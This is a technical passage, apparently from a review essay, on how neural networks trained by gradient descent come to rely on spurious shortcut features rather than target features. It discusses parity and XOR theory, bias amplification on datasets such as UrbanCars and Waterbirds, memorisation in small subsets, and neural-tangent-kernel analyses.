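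The 2,000 candidates are the inputs and their opposites, and 0.225 is half the difference between the shortcut's 95% agreement rate and an irrelevant input's 50%. This bound is loose. Calculating the probabilities directly gives about 30 examples, which is still at least as many as the task needs.

A more complicated task would need only slightly more information. If the label could depend on any combination of up to five inputs in the same odd-or-even way, there would be about 17 trillion candidate rules, but 51 examples would be enough to rule out the wrong ones.

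So information alone does not favour the shortcut if the learner knows what kind of rule to look for. A learner that also considers single inputs, and prefers the simplest rule that fits, can reject the shortcut only after seeing a conflicting example. A sample of 27 contains no such example about a quarter of the time, and it takes 90 examples to be 99% sure of at least one. A small subset without conflicting examples does lack information, but this misleads only a learner that already prefers the shortcut.

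### What gradient descent responds to

Gradient descent trains a neural network by changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces the average loss, rather than by trying every rule, so it needs some sign of which direction is better. The shortcut provides one immediately because it correlates with the label by itself. Each of the two XOR inputs is on equally often for positive and negative labels, so only their combination is informative.

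Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied this difficulty with sparse parities, in which the label depends on whether an odd or even number of k relevant inputs are on. XOR is the case k = 2. A learner that has guessed only some of the relevant inputs gets no useful feedback, because its guess has zero correlation with the label.

With n inputs, about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the k relevant ones. But a method that sees only noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent with noisy gradients does, needs on the order of nᵏ such averages. The difficulty depends on the method, because Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, finds a parity quickly when the labels contain no errors. When some labels are wrong, researchers believe that no method does much better than trying every combination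 of k inputs, according to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023).

For methods that learn from correlations, this also affects how many examples are needed. According to *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), each example provides one number for each of d inputs, so a method that needs dᵏ numbers needs at least dᵏ⁻¹ examples. Ignoring constants, a task with 1,000 inputs would need about a thousand examples if two inputs are relevant, as in XOR, but a million if three are and a billion if four are.

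Gradient descent also needs more examples than necessary to learn the shortcut. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, averaged over n examples from the counting example. The weight on the shortcut becomes proportional to 0.9, and the other 999 weights pick up random noise that shrinks as n grows. Its bias-aligned accuracy is then approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(0.9\sqrt{n/1{,}000}\right)$$

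where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Training examples | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 56% | 44% |
| 400 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 10% |

With 27 examples, the model has barely learned the shortcut, although 30 would be enough to identify it by counting. The model isn't restricted to the one input that matters, so noise in all the others affects its answers. As the number of examples grows, the shortcut becomes easier to distinguish from the noise, while the weights on the two XOR inputs tend to zero. A linear model can't represent an XOR, and a network with a hidden layer can do so only after it has learned the right combination.

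Such networks do learn parities. Barak and colleagues trained several types on problems with up to 30 inputs and four relevant ones. The error usually stayed near chance for most of training, then fell suddenly, even though the weights on the relevant inputs had been growing steadily. If training stops early, a network may therefore still perform at chance even if it has made progress towards learning the task.

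### The XOR theorem

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed how a network trains on both features at once. Their data closely match the counting example. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two inputs, and the third matches the label except in a share λ of examples. The remaining inputs are random noise.

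The network has one hidden layer of p units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

A unit is on when its weighted sum w·x is positive, and its output weight a determines whether it pushes the answer towards the positive or the negative label. Four units can represent the XOR perfectly, with two responding when the inputs differ and two when they match. To use the shortcut, a unit only needs a large weight on the third input. The network's weights all start small and random, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates them after each batch of examples.

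#### Why the shortcut grows first

At the start, the network's output is close to zero and all examples influence the update almost equally. The average push on a unit's weights is then approximately

$$\text{towards the shortcut: } |a|\left(\tfrac12-\lambda\right), \qquad \text{towards the task: } \tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}\,|a|\,P$$

P is the probability that the two task inputs determine whether the unit is on. When the starting weights are spread evenly over 1,000 inputs, the noise inputs usually determine this, so P is about 3.6%. With 5% conflicting examples, the push towards the shortcut is about 0.45|a|, roughly 36 times the push towards the task, which is about 0.013|a|.

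In some units, the shortcut weight starts with the wrong sign for the output weight. A very short first phase corrects this. After that, each of the two weights grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The weights for the task can also grow by a constant factor at each step, but they start smaller by a factor of about √d. After about log log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the network predicts almost entirely from the shortcut.

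#### How the shortcut suppresses the task

In the next phase, the shortcut suppresses growth in the task's weights, which was already slow. The loss gives each example an influence of 1/(1 + e^γ) on the update, where the margin γ is positive if the network's answer is right and grows with its confidence. At a margin of 3, an example has an influence of about 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the start.

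A network that confidently follows the shortcut has large positive margins on aligned examples, so they hardly affect the update. Each conflicting example has a negative margin and affects the update strongly, but there are few of them. Neither group therefore does much to make the network learn the XOR, and the shortcut's weights keep growing, though more slowly.

The theorem covers training up to about log(d)/η steps, which is also how long SGD takes to learn the XOR when there is no shortcut. (With larger starting weights, the result covers slightly fewer steps.) With high probability, the network then satisfies

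$$\text{aligned accuracy} \ge 1-d^{-C}, \qquad \text{conflicting accuracy} \le d^{-C}$$

for a large constant C. As the number of inputs grows, aligned accuracy approaches 100% and conflicting accuracy approaches 0%. Enough training to learn the task in isolation produces a network that uses only the shortcut.

This requires the share λ of conflicting examples to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, so a fixed share of 5% does not meet the condition. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this condition only for the suppression phase. Their result on the shortcut's early growth also holds for a fixed share.

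Since every step uses new examples, the step counts also indicate how much data each feature takes. The network relies on the shortcut after about log log(d)/η steps, compared with log(d)/η for learning the XOR alone. With d = 1,000, the shortcut would need 28% as many examples if the constants were equal, which the theorem doesn't establish. This advantage is much smaller than the difference between a few hundred images and a full dataset that the small-subset view suggests. It should be larger for more complex tasks.

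### When the task catches up

If the share of conflicting examples is fixed, the shortcut's weights eventually stop growing. The network is then so confident in the shortcut that errors on conflicting examples push its weights down as strongly as aligned examples push them up. This happens at a margin of

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

At that margin, aligned examples are a share 1 − λ of the data and each has an influence of λ, while conflicting examples are a share λ and each has an influence of 1 − λ. The two groups' contributions cancel for the shortcut but add up to 2λ(1 − λ) for the task, because learning the XOR helps on both kinds of example.

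LaBonte and Muthukumar use this to calculate when the task overtakes the shortcut in an idealised network with a single representative unit. The task's weight grows exponentially at a rate R from its initial size w₀, and overtakes at time τ*:

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*, \qquad \tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{R}$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With an initial task weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives:

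| Share of conflicting examples | Growth rate R | Crossing time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.396 | 12.6 | about 250 |
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 18.4 | about 370 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 59.0 | about 1,180 |

With a tenth as many conflicting examples, the task takes 4.7 times as long to overtake the shortcut. If the network gets fresh batches of the same size, it has by then seen fewer than half as many conflicting examples in total. The time to overtake therefore depends mostly on how often the network sees conflicting examples, though not in exact proportion.

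These times are approximate because the formula assumes that the shortcut has already reached its final size and ignores the effect of the growing task weight on the margins. A network with many units may also behave differently. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of conflicting examples, several units learned the XOR around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples in batches of 5,000. Other units continued to encode the shortcut, so learning the task didn't erase it.

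### Fresh data and reused subsets

The theorem assumes that every training step uses fresh data and requires batches much larger than the number of inputs. An experiment on a small subset reuses the same examples many times. Dharmasiri and colleagues, for example, trained on the same 400 UrbanCars images for 2,000 epochs. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that handling reused data would require different techniques.

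A reused subset may behave differently partly because the model can memorise it. With 400 examples and 1,000 inputs, even a linear model can usually fit every training label by using accidental patterns in the noise inputs. It would then classify the 20 or so conflicting examples correctly without learning the XOR, and those examples would stop pushing it towards the task. Fresh conflicting examples can't lose their influence this way, so reuse could make the shortcut's advantage larger than in the theorem.

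But reusing examples can also help a network learn difficult features from fewer of them. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) studied tasks in which the label is a polynomial function of the input along a single unknown direction. When they used each batch twice, a two-layer network learned such functions from close to the minimum possible number of examples. The second gradient on the same examples contains a term that acts like a transformation of their labels, which can reveal a pattern that doesn't show up in simple correlations.

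This may not apply to an XOR. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, note that using the data twice does not give the same benefit for functions such as squares, which have the same value for an input and its negative. In the task they studied, the label is the square of the input's component along an unknown direction. With d inputs, SGD that sees each example once needs on the order of d log d examples. Gradient descent on the whole dataset needs on the order of d, but only if they cap the square at large values. Without the cap, they found no saving in their analysis of one standard training loss.

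At 1,000 inputs, log d is about 7, so reuse could matter for a subset of a few thousand examples. But neither paper includes a shortcut, and the theory doesn't establish whether memorisation or more efficient learning would have the larger effect. The XOR theorem is good evidence that gradient descent can favour a shortcut when the data contain enough information about the task, but it doesn't predict what a network will learn from a particular subset of 400 images.

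### Features of different complexity

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) went beyond a one-input shortcut and a two-input task by varying the complexity of both features. They built datasets in which the shortcut is the parity of s inputs and the task is the parity of c other inputs, and compared the gradients at the start of training. In the case they analyse, the signal that distinguishes a feature's inputs from noise inputs shrinks by a factor of about √n for each additional input in the parity, where n is the total number of inputs. The shortcut's signal is also smaller by a factor of 1 − 2λ because the shortcut sometimes disagrees with the label.

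For example, if there are 1,001 inputs, the shortcut combines two of them, the task combines four, and the shortcut disagrees with the label in 5% of examples, then the shortcut's initial signal is about 900 times as strong as the task's. If the shortcut and the task combine the same number of inputs, the shortcut's signal is weaker, because only the task always matches the label.

Fazla and Hashemi derive a related condition for a model in which each feature has a strength β in the input. The shortcut grows faster at first if

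$$\beta_{\text{shortcut}}\,(2\alpha-1) > \beta_{\text{target}}$$

where α is the correlation strength. At 95%, the shortcut has to be at least 1.1 times as strong as the target feature. At 70%, it has to be 2.5 times as strong. A less reliable shortcut can still win, but only if it is correspondingly easier to learn.

Qiu and colleagues find that once the network has learned the shortcut, the gradient towards the task falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would be without a shortcut, where λ is the fraction of examples that conflict with the shortcut. The gradient falls to 36% when a tenth of examples conflict, 19% at 5% and 4% at 1%. This agrees with the growth rate in the XOR analysis, where the examples' average influence falls from one half to 2λ(1 − λ). A simpler shortcut slows learning of the task more because the network learns the shortcut sooner, which starts the slowdown earlier.

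Experiments with a two-layer network showed the same pattern. Simpler shortcuts usually delayed learning of the task longer, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the task delayed it noticeably. Training time changed little as correlation strength increased to about 80%, then rose steeply. When Qiu and colleagues supplied unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the task perfectly, even at a correlation strength of 99%.

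With limited data, networks often didn't learn the task. Many runs on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, with 20 inputs each, ended with low accuracy, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. Other fixed-size experiments used staircase functions, in which the network can learn simple parts of a feature first and build on them. With 60,000 examples and a correlation strength of 90% between the shortcut and the label, accuracy on balanced data was 78%, compared with 88% when the shortcut didn't predict the label.

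The difference was larger with real photographs. The task was to tell cats from dogs, and each image also contained a truck or a car that matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy was about 69% with this shortcut and 85% when the vehicle did not predict the animal. A shortcut can therefore increase the amount of data a network needs to learn the task, as well as being easy to learn. Training on each feature separately would miss this effect, although it is the cleanest way to compare their data needs.

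The staircase experiments also show that a network doesn't always learn the shortcut first. When the shortcut and the task had similar complexity, the network learned parts of both at the same time and at no point in training relied on the shortcut alone. Qiu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks hide this because their shortcuts are much simpler than their tasks. If they are right, evidence from coloured digits or Waterbirds may overstate how well a small subset isolates the shortcut in other datasets.

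### Changing which feature is easier

Difficulty is a weak explanation if "easy" just means whatever a network learns first. It is more convincing if researchers can change the difficulty and predict the result. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* includes two experiments of this kind, separate from its tests of subset size.

In the first, Hall and colleagues swapped the label and the shortcut. In their original CIFAR-100 setup, inversion was the shortcut and the correlation strength was 80%. Networks quickly became accurate on aligned images, but their accuracy on conflicting images started very low and rose slowly, so bias amplification was highest early in training.

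They then used inversion as the label and object type as the shortcut. The correlation strength and the kinds of images stayed the same, but the networks now dampened the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. Most of this dampening disappeared later, as the networks began to use the objects as well. The reversal appeared in the average of 50 networks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

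Inversion and object type predict each other equally well, so the reversal shows that correlation strength alone does not determine which feature a network learns first. It extends the earlier comparison by Nam and colleagues, who swapped colour and digit but reported only accuracy after training.

In the second experiment, Hall and colleagues varied the difficulty gradually. They blended two photographs from CIFAR-10, such as an aeroplane that determines the label and a bird that serves as the shortcut:

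$$\text{image} = v \times \text{shortcut photograph} + (1-v) \times \text{label photograph}$$

When v is 0, only the aeroplane is visible, and when v is 1, only the bird is. The researchers could set v independently of how often the bird matched the label, and they tested three correlation strengths with 20 networks each.

Bias amplification was negative when the shortcut photograph was faint. It began to rise at v = 0.5, once that photograph was more visible than the other, and became positive at higher values. The result fits the explanation well because Hall and colleagues set the difficulty before training instead of inferring it from what the networks learned.

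The negative values are less informative than the rise, because ordinary mistakes also lower bias amplification. At the other extreme, the network receives only the shortcut photograph, so it can't use anything else. The most useful evidence comes from the middle of the range, where both photographs are visible and reliance changes with their relative visibility.

Relative difficulty may also explain why the background of UrbanCars needed fewer images than the smaller extra object, since the background resembles a shortcut photograph with a high v. But Hall and colleagues did not vary the number of training images in the swap or the blending experiment. They showed that difficulty affects which feature a network learns first and how much it relies on each, but they did not test whether the easier feature also needs fewer examples. Inferring that it does is reasonable for networks that see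 fresh data at each step, where learning sooner means learning from fewer examples, but a fixed subset needs a separate test. Difficulty also depends on the network, since pretraining can make a feature easier to use.

### Changing the learning method

If the shortcut's advantage comes from the learning method, changing the method should change which feature the network favours. Li, Gai and Zhang reach this conclusion with a theory in which each training example strengthens either a part of the network that detects the shortcut or a part that detects the target feature. The shortcut has an early advantage if it explains more of the variation in the data. In the long run, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while SGD with small batches favours the target because random variation between batches can move the network away from the shortcut.

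The theory assumes that the two parts of the network already exist and do not affect each other. Qiu and colleagues, and later LaBonte and Muthukumar, found largely separate groups of units for the two features, which makes the assumption more plausible. The kind of randomness also matters, since Li, Gai and Zhang report that smaller batches reduced shortcut bias on coloured digits but adding random noise to the images increased it.

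Batch size could affect comparisons between subsets. Hu and colleagues used batches of 256 images for every training set size, which is 3.2% of the full 8,000 images but 32% of the smallest subset. If gradients vary as much between images in the smallest subset as in the full set, and each batch is drawn at random without repeats, the variance between batches is about 30% lower for the smallest subset. According to Li, Gai and Zhang's theory, this lower variance should favour the shortcut somewhat. Using batches of 26 images for the smallest subset would keep the batch at about the same share of the data but make each gradient much noisier. Testing several batch sizes at each subset size would show whether batch size accounts for part of the result.

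## Whether fewer examples act like fewer training steps

Papers on shortcuts often treat "learned from little data" and "learned early in training" as the same fact. But a model whose training stops early has seen many examples a few times each, while a model trained on a small subset has usually seen few examples many times each. With n distinct examples, T updates and B examples per update, the average number of passes over each example is

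$$\text{passes} = \frac{B\,T}{n}$$

Stopping early reduces the number of passes by lowering T, whereas taking a subset increases it by lowering n. The table applies this to UrbanCars, with the batch size of 256 that Hu and colleagues used. It gives the number of images that conflict with one shortcut, such as the background.

| Training | Updates | Different conflicting images | Times the network sees each |
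|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 images, 100 epochs | about 3,100 | 400 | 100 |
| 8,000 images, 2 epochs | about 60 | 400 | 2 |
| 800 images, 100 epochs | about 310 | about 40 | 100 |
| 800 images, 1,000 epochs | about 3,100 | about 40 | 1,000 |

Conflicting images make up about 5% of the data in every row, so an average batch contains about 13 of them. A random subset of 800 usually contains between 29 and 51 different ones. The aligned images also show cars, but they don't train the network to rely on the car rather than the background. A subset therefore provides far fewer conflicting images from which to learn the task, even though the correlation is equally strong.

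### Memorising the conflicting examples

Hu and colleagues trained networks on the full CelebA and UrbanCars sets for 30 epochs and measured the error on each group of training images after every epoch. The error fell in all groups, including the conflicting ones, with both standard training and generalised cross-entropy. By the end, the networks' errors could no longer be used to identify the conflicting images.

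Stopping after one or two epochs avoids this, but Hu and colleagues found that the networks had not fully learned the shortcuts by then and still misclassified some aligned images. Aligned images are so common that even a modest error rate on them produces many errors. If a network misclassified all 780 UrbanCars training images on which at least one shortcut conflicts, and 10% of the 7,220 aligned ones, almost half of its errors would be aligned images. Choosing a better stopping point would require validation images with known shortcuts, which these methods are meant to do without.

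A subset helps because a network can't memorise images it never sees, however long it trains. With 800 training images, about 700 of the 780 conflicting images are left out. The network may still memorise the 80 or so that are included.

A smaller training set makes memorisation easier. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) uses a measure called effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Training for fewer steps generally lowers this limit, because the number of updates is part of the procedure. Using fewer examples doesn't change the limit, but it makes the training set more likely to fall below it.

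A network can also memorise the conflicting training images and still rely on the shortcuts for new images. After 100 epochs on the full UrbanCars set, accuracy was still only about 21% on test images where both shortcuts conflicted. Memorisation does, however, make the network useless for detecting conflicting training images.

But the subset results from Hu and colleagues don't show that a subset avoids the drawback of early stopping. Their network trained on 800 UrbanCars images misclassified 20% of aligned test images. At that rate, it would misclassify about 1,300 of the unseen aligned training images, nearly twice the number of unseen conflicting ones. It received only a tenth as many updates, so, like a network stopped early, it may have had too little training to learn the shortcuts fully.

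### Confidence after a similar number of updates

Utama and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of fewer examples from that of fewer training steps. On the version of MNLI with added number codes, they compared a BERT model trained on 5,000 pairs for one epoch with one trained on 2,000 pairs for three. The first gave most of its answers a probability of about 0.4, while the second gave its answers high probabilities. At 32 pairs per update, the first model had about 156 updates and the second about 188. The second had 60% fewer distinct pairs but only 20% more updates, so repetition probably explains most of the difference in confidence.

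The shallow model's confidence matters for the debiasing method because one version weights each training pair by 1 − p, where p is the shallow model's probability for the correct label. If the model gives its chosen label 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each, the weight is 0.6 for a pair it gets right and 0.7 for a pair it gets wrong, so the two hardly differ. If it gives its chosen label 0.95 and splits the rest evenly, the weights are 0.05 and about 0.98.

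But a more confident model has not necessarily learned more about the shortcut. Raising the first model's probabilities to a high power and rescaling them to sum to one would also make it confident, without any more training. The comparison shows that repeating a few examples produces a different model from seeing many examples once, but not which model relies more on the codes.

Utama and colleagues searched a small grid of subset sizes and epochs, the kind needed to answer this question, but they report only the combinations they chose.

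Their full-data runs show how far a model can recover from early shortcut use. Accuracy with wrong codes was almost 0% early in training but much higher by the end:

| Share of coded training pairs with the correct code | Final accuracy, correct codes | Final accuracy, wrong codes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 61.7% |
| 80% | 95.3% | 70.4% |
| 70% | 92.8% | 75.5% |
| 60% | 90.9% | 78.5% |

Either the extra updates or the extra counterexamples could explain this recovery, because every update in the first epoch uses new pairs. In the 90% setting, the full training set has about 11,800 pairs with a wrong code, while a random 2,000 pairs would have about 60. If a model trained on those 2,000 pairs for as many updates didn't recover, the likely reason would be the missing counterexamples.

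### Opposite effects on bias amplification

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* provides the most direct evidence that using fewer examples has a different effect from training for fewer steps, because Hall and colleagues varied each separately with the same network, dataset and shortcut. On the full dataset, bias amplification was strongest early in training, so fewer steps went with more amplification. When the number of steps was fixed, though, amplification was lower for the smallest subsets than for medium-sized ones.

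Ordinary mistakes can lower this measure, as explained earlier, but the results still reveal something about the kind of mistakes. Amplification is the share of test images that are conflicting and misclassified, minus the share that are aligned and misclassified. The total error is the sum of the same two shares, so

$$\text{misclassified aligned share} = \frac{\text{total error} - \text{BiasAmp}}{2}$$

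As the subsets shrank below the size at which amplification peaked, total error rose and amplification fell, so the networks must have misclassified more aligned images, which they would have classified correctly by following the shortcut. They may still have relied on it heavily for other images. By contrast, a network early in its training on the full dataset errs mainly on conflicting images, as expected if it follows the shortcut.

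The learning-rate schedule complicates this comparison, because the networks with the least data may have spent most of their updates at the lowest rate. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that when the learning rate starts to fall earlier, fewer repetitions of the same data are enough to harm a language model. The paper suggests that a model fits repeated examples more closely at a low rate.

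The learning rate may also affect shortcuts directly. According to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), large rates make a network's outputs grow quickly, so conflicting examples that it confidently gets wrong come to dominate the loss and push the network away from the shortcut. With small rates, a network can keep the shortcut and memorise the conflicting examples. The effect of large rates takes time, which early stopping cuts short, and it requires conflicting examples that the network still gets wrong. Training on a small subset can allow enough time, but the network may soon memorise the subset's 40 conflicting images, which then have little influence.

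### Separating the groups early in training

Theory offers a reason to expect aligned and conflicting examples to look different to a network within the first few updates. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on a squared loss. Each example is the sum of a target feature, a shortcut and random noise, and the features point in unrelated directions. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. After t updates, the two features contribute to its output in proportion to

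$$\text{target: } t\,\lVert v_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } t\,\lVert v_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

The length of v is the strength of a feature. Of the n training examples, n_c belong to class c, n_{c,s} belong to class c and contain the shortcut s, and n_{c',s} contain s but belong to the other class, c'.

In UrbanCars, 3,800 urban cars and 200 country cars have urban backgrounds. The last fraction is (3,800 − 200)/8,000 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the target feature. If the background is twice as strong as the car, it contributes 3.6 times as much to the output. The background raises the output for the correct class on aligned images and lowers it on conflicting ones, so the outputs for the two groups diverge. Yang, Gan and colleagues prove that this separates nearly all the training examples if the aligned groups are large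 enough and the shortcut is strong enough compared with the noise.

The average effect carries over to a small subset, because a random tenth has about 380 and 20 such images, and (380 − 20)/800 is still 0.45. Fazla and Hashemi prove a similar result, in which the expected loss early in training is below log 2 on aligned examples and above it on conflicting ones. Their condition also depends on the correlation strength rather than the number of examples.

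The noise, however, does depend on the number of examples, n. In the proof by Yang, Gan and colleagues, the random error in each feature's contribution shrinks as 1/√n, so it is about 3.2 times as large with a tenth of the data. The theorem also requires n to be at least d^(1+α), where d is the number of inputs and α is a constant between 0 and 1/4. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 inputs, so the 60,000 images of coloured MNIST meet the requirement but a subset of 2,000 does not. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has about 150,000 inputs, so even the full UrbanCars set has far too few images.

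The separation may persist even when this requirement isn't met. In the earlier counting example, a linear model trained for one update on 400 examples with 1,000 inputs still scored 72% on aligned examples and 28% on conflicting ones. The separation may weaken gradually as the subset shrinks. A more serious mismatch is in training length. The theorem covers only the first updates, but experiments on subsets often run for hundreds of epochs, long enough to memorise the data.

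The separation also appears outside the theorem's conditions. Yang, Gan and colleagues built a method, SPARE, that clusters the examples of each class by the network's early outputs and then samples the smaller clusters more often. With pretrained networks, they formed the clusters after one or two epochs. On UrbanCars, they clustered after the second epoch, and worst-group accuracy rose from 28.4% to 76.9%. The separation took longer in a network trained from scratch on part of ImageNet, and they used the outputs from its eighth epoch.

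This seems to contradict the finding by Hu and colleagues that one or two epochs are too few. Pretraining may explain part of the difference, but the two methods also use the network's outputs differently. Hu and colleagues checked whether the network's answer was right, while SPARE uses the outputs to find groups within a class. A shortcut can be visible in the outputs before the answers are reliable. If all outputs for a class are shifted in the same direction, many aligned images may be misclassified but still be clearly separate from the conflicting ones.

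### A grid of subset size and updates

To separate data from steps, researchers would have to vary both independently. The two runs by Hu and colleagues at the extremes fill only two cells of the smallest useful grid, shown here with bias-aligned accuracy on UrbanCars:

| | About 310 updates | About 3,100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 800 images | 80.0% | no result |
| 8,000 images | no result | 92.4% |

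If 8,000 images also gave about 80% accuracy after 310 updates, and 800 images gave about 92% after 3,100, the fall in accuracy would come from the shorter training. If accuracy depended only on the number of images, the fall would come from the lack of data. Dharmasiri and colleagues found high aligned accuracy when they trained on 800 images without reducing the number of updates, which supports the first explanation, but they used a larger, pretrained network.

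No published study appears to have measured reliance on a shortcut while varying the number of examples and the number of training steps independently. In the theorem by LaBonte and Muthukumar, every update uses fresh examples, so examples and steps always increase together. Subramonian and colleagues consider both training time and the number of examples in their linear theory, but they measure differences in error between groups rather than reliance on a shortcut.

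*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compared networks trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 synthetic images with networks that saw 5 million such images once, in experiments that did not involve shortcuts. After the same number of updates, the two had similar test error, measured by the probability given to wrong labels. The comparison ended once the network with reused images made errors on only 1% of its training set. If shortcuts behave the same way, a small subset acts like the full dataset until the network has nearly memorised the subset, which happens sooner with fewer images. But two networks with similar average error could still differ greatly on the 5% of images that conflict with a shortcut.

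In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) did build a full grid for arithmetic tasks. In one task, a small transformer had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and it was scored on how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it predicted correctly.

| Distinct examples | Score after 30 million examples, counting repeats | Score after about 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
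| 1 million | 20 | 21 |
| 5 million | 20 | about 38 |
| 25 million | 13 | 62 |
| 100 million | 13 | 37 |
| Unlimited | 13 | 27 |

The smallest sets led to the fastest learning at first but soon stopped helping, and the best set size grew with the length of training. Repeating examples can therefore help a model learn a difficult task, which might shorten the delay between learning a shortcut and learning the task. However, even these small sets contain millions of examples, so the result may not apply to a few hundred photographs.

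A shortcut grid would also have to specify the batch size. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that with larger batches, repeated and fresh data stay equivalent for more epochs but fewer updates, so a rule such as "four epochs are safe" holds only for a particular batch size. For UrbanCars, the grid should cover sizes from 400 to 8,000 images and from 30 to 3,000 updates, with a fixed batch size and a learning-rate schedule scaled to the length of each run. Each point would need accuracy on aligned and conflicting test images, and on the conflicting images in the training subset. The training accuracy would show when the network memorises its few counterexamples, and the test accuracies would show whether it then relies more on the shortcut.

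## Whether pretraining and model size change the data needed

Pretraining gives a network useful features before it sees any biased examples. If these include the target feature, the network may learn the task from as little data as it needs to learn the shortcut. But if the network already associates the shortcut with the label, it may learn the shortcut from even less data.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

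*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* offers a way to measure how easily a given network learns a given set of labels. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by the gradients of the network's output f with respect to its parameters θ:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A large kernel value for two inputs means that a training step on one strongly changes the network's output for the other. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that the network learns at a single rate. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along eigenfunction i shrinks over training time t as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the eigenvalue, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn.

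The theory covers linear networks and data that form clusters, with bias-aligned examples in the large clusters and bias-conflicting ones in the small clusters. If the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, a cluster with a share π of the data has

$$\lambda = \sigma^2 + \pi, \qquad w = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}$$

Here σ² is the average variance within clusters, and w is the size of the trained network's weight on that cluster's direction. Suppose an aligned cluster has 47.5% of the data and a conflicting one has 2.5%. With σ² = 0.01, the network learns the aligned direction 14 times as fast as the conflicting one, but the final weight on it is only 1.4 times as large. With σ² = 1, the network learns the aligned direction only 1.4 times as fast, but the final weight is 13 times as large. A shortcut can therefore dominate a trained network without being much faster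 to learn. Both formulas depend on shares of the data and assume unlimited examples, so we can't use them to work out how small a subset can be.

#### Measuring availability

For a list g of labels, each +1 or −1, the paper defines availability as

$$A = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. Availability is high when g lines up with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on the training set and calculated K from 500 random training images. They used the 500 images only to measure the kernel, so the result does not show that 500 images are enough to learn the shortcut.

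For Waterbirds, they defined the "shortcut label" of each combination of bird and background as the label the trained network usually predicted for it on the test set. By this rule, only waterbirds on water count as waterbirds, so the shortcut label is not simply the background. It differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land. The training set has 56 of these, so the comparison depends on about six of the 500 images.

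After 1,000 updates, the shortcut label's availability was higher by 0.0153 ± 0.045 with cross-entropy loss and by 0.0182 ± 0.0079 with squared error. Both differences are small. The error range for cross-entropy may be a misprint, since it is so much wider than the one for squared error.

In one test, availability also failed to identify the background as the shortcut. The birds were 40% smaller and the network was not pretrained. The background label had lower availability than the true label, but the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background label. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, because landbirds make up more than three quarters of the training set.

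Availability rose with correlation strength, as the theory predicts for larger aligned clusters. But part of the rise may be automatic, because a network's kernel tends to adapt to the training labels and so should also align better with other labels the more often they match the training labels.

#### With and without pretraining

The paper's test of pretraining used photographs of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were bright. Without pretraining, the shortcut label had higher availability than the true label both early and late in training, and the network's predictions depended on the shortcut. After pretraining on ImageNet, the true label had higher availability throughout, and the predictions depended more on the animal.

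The paper's explanation is that ImageNet contains cats and dogs, so the pretrained network already had the target feature. But ImageNet also contains dozens of kinds of bird, and the pretrained network still relied on the background in Waterbirds, correctly labelling 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. Pretraining on the target objects evidently doesn't always keep a network from relying on a shortcut.

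*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that the final layers relied more on the target feature when the earlier layers had learned from unbiased data, although these networks made more errors on fully skewed datasets. The kernel study shows that pretraining can change which feature a network tends to use. It did not vary the size of the training set, so it doesn't show how many examples a network needs to learn either feature.

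### Fine-tuning a language model on a few examples

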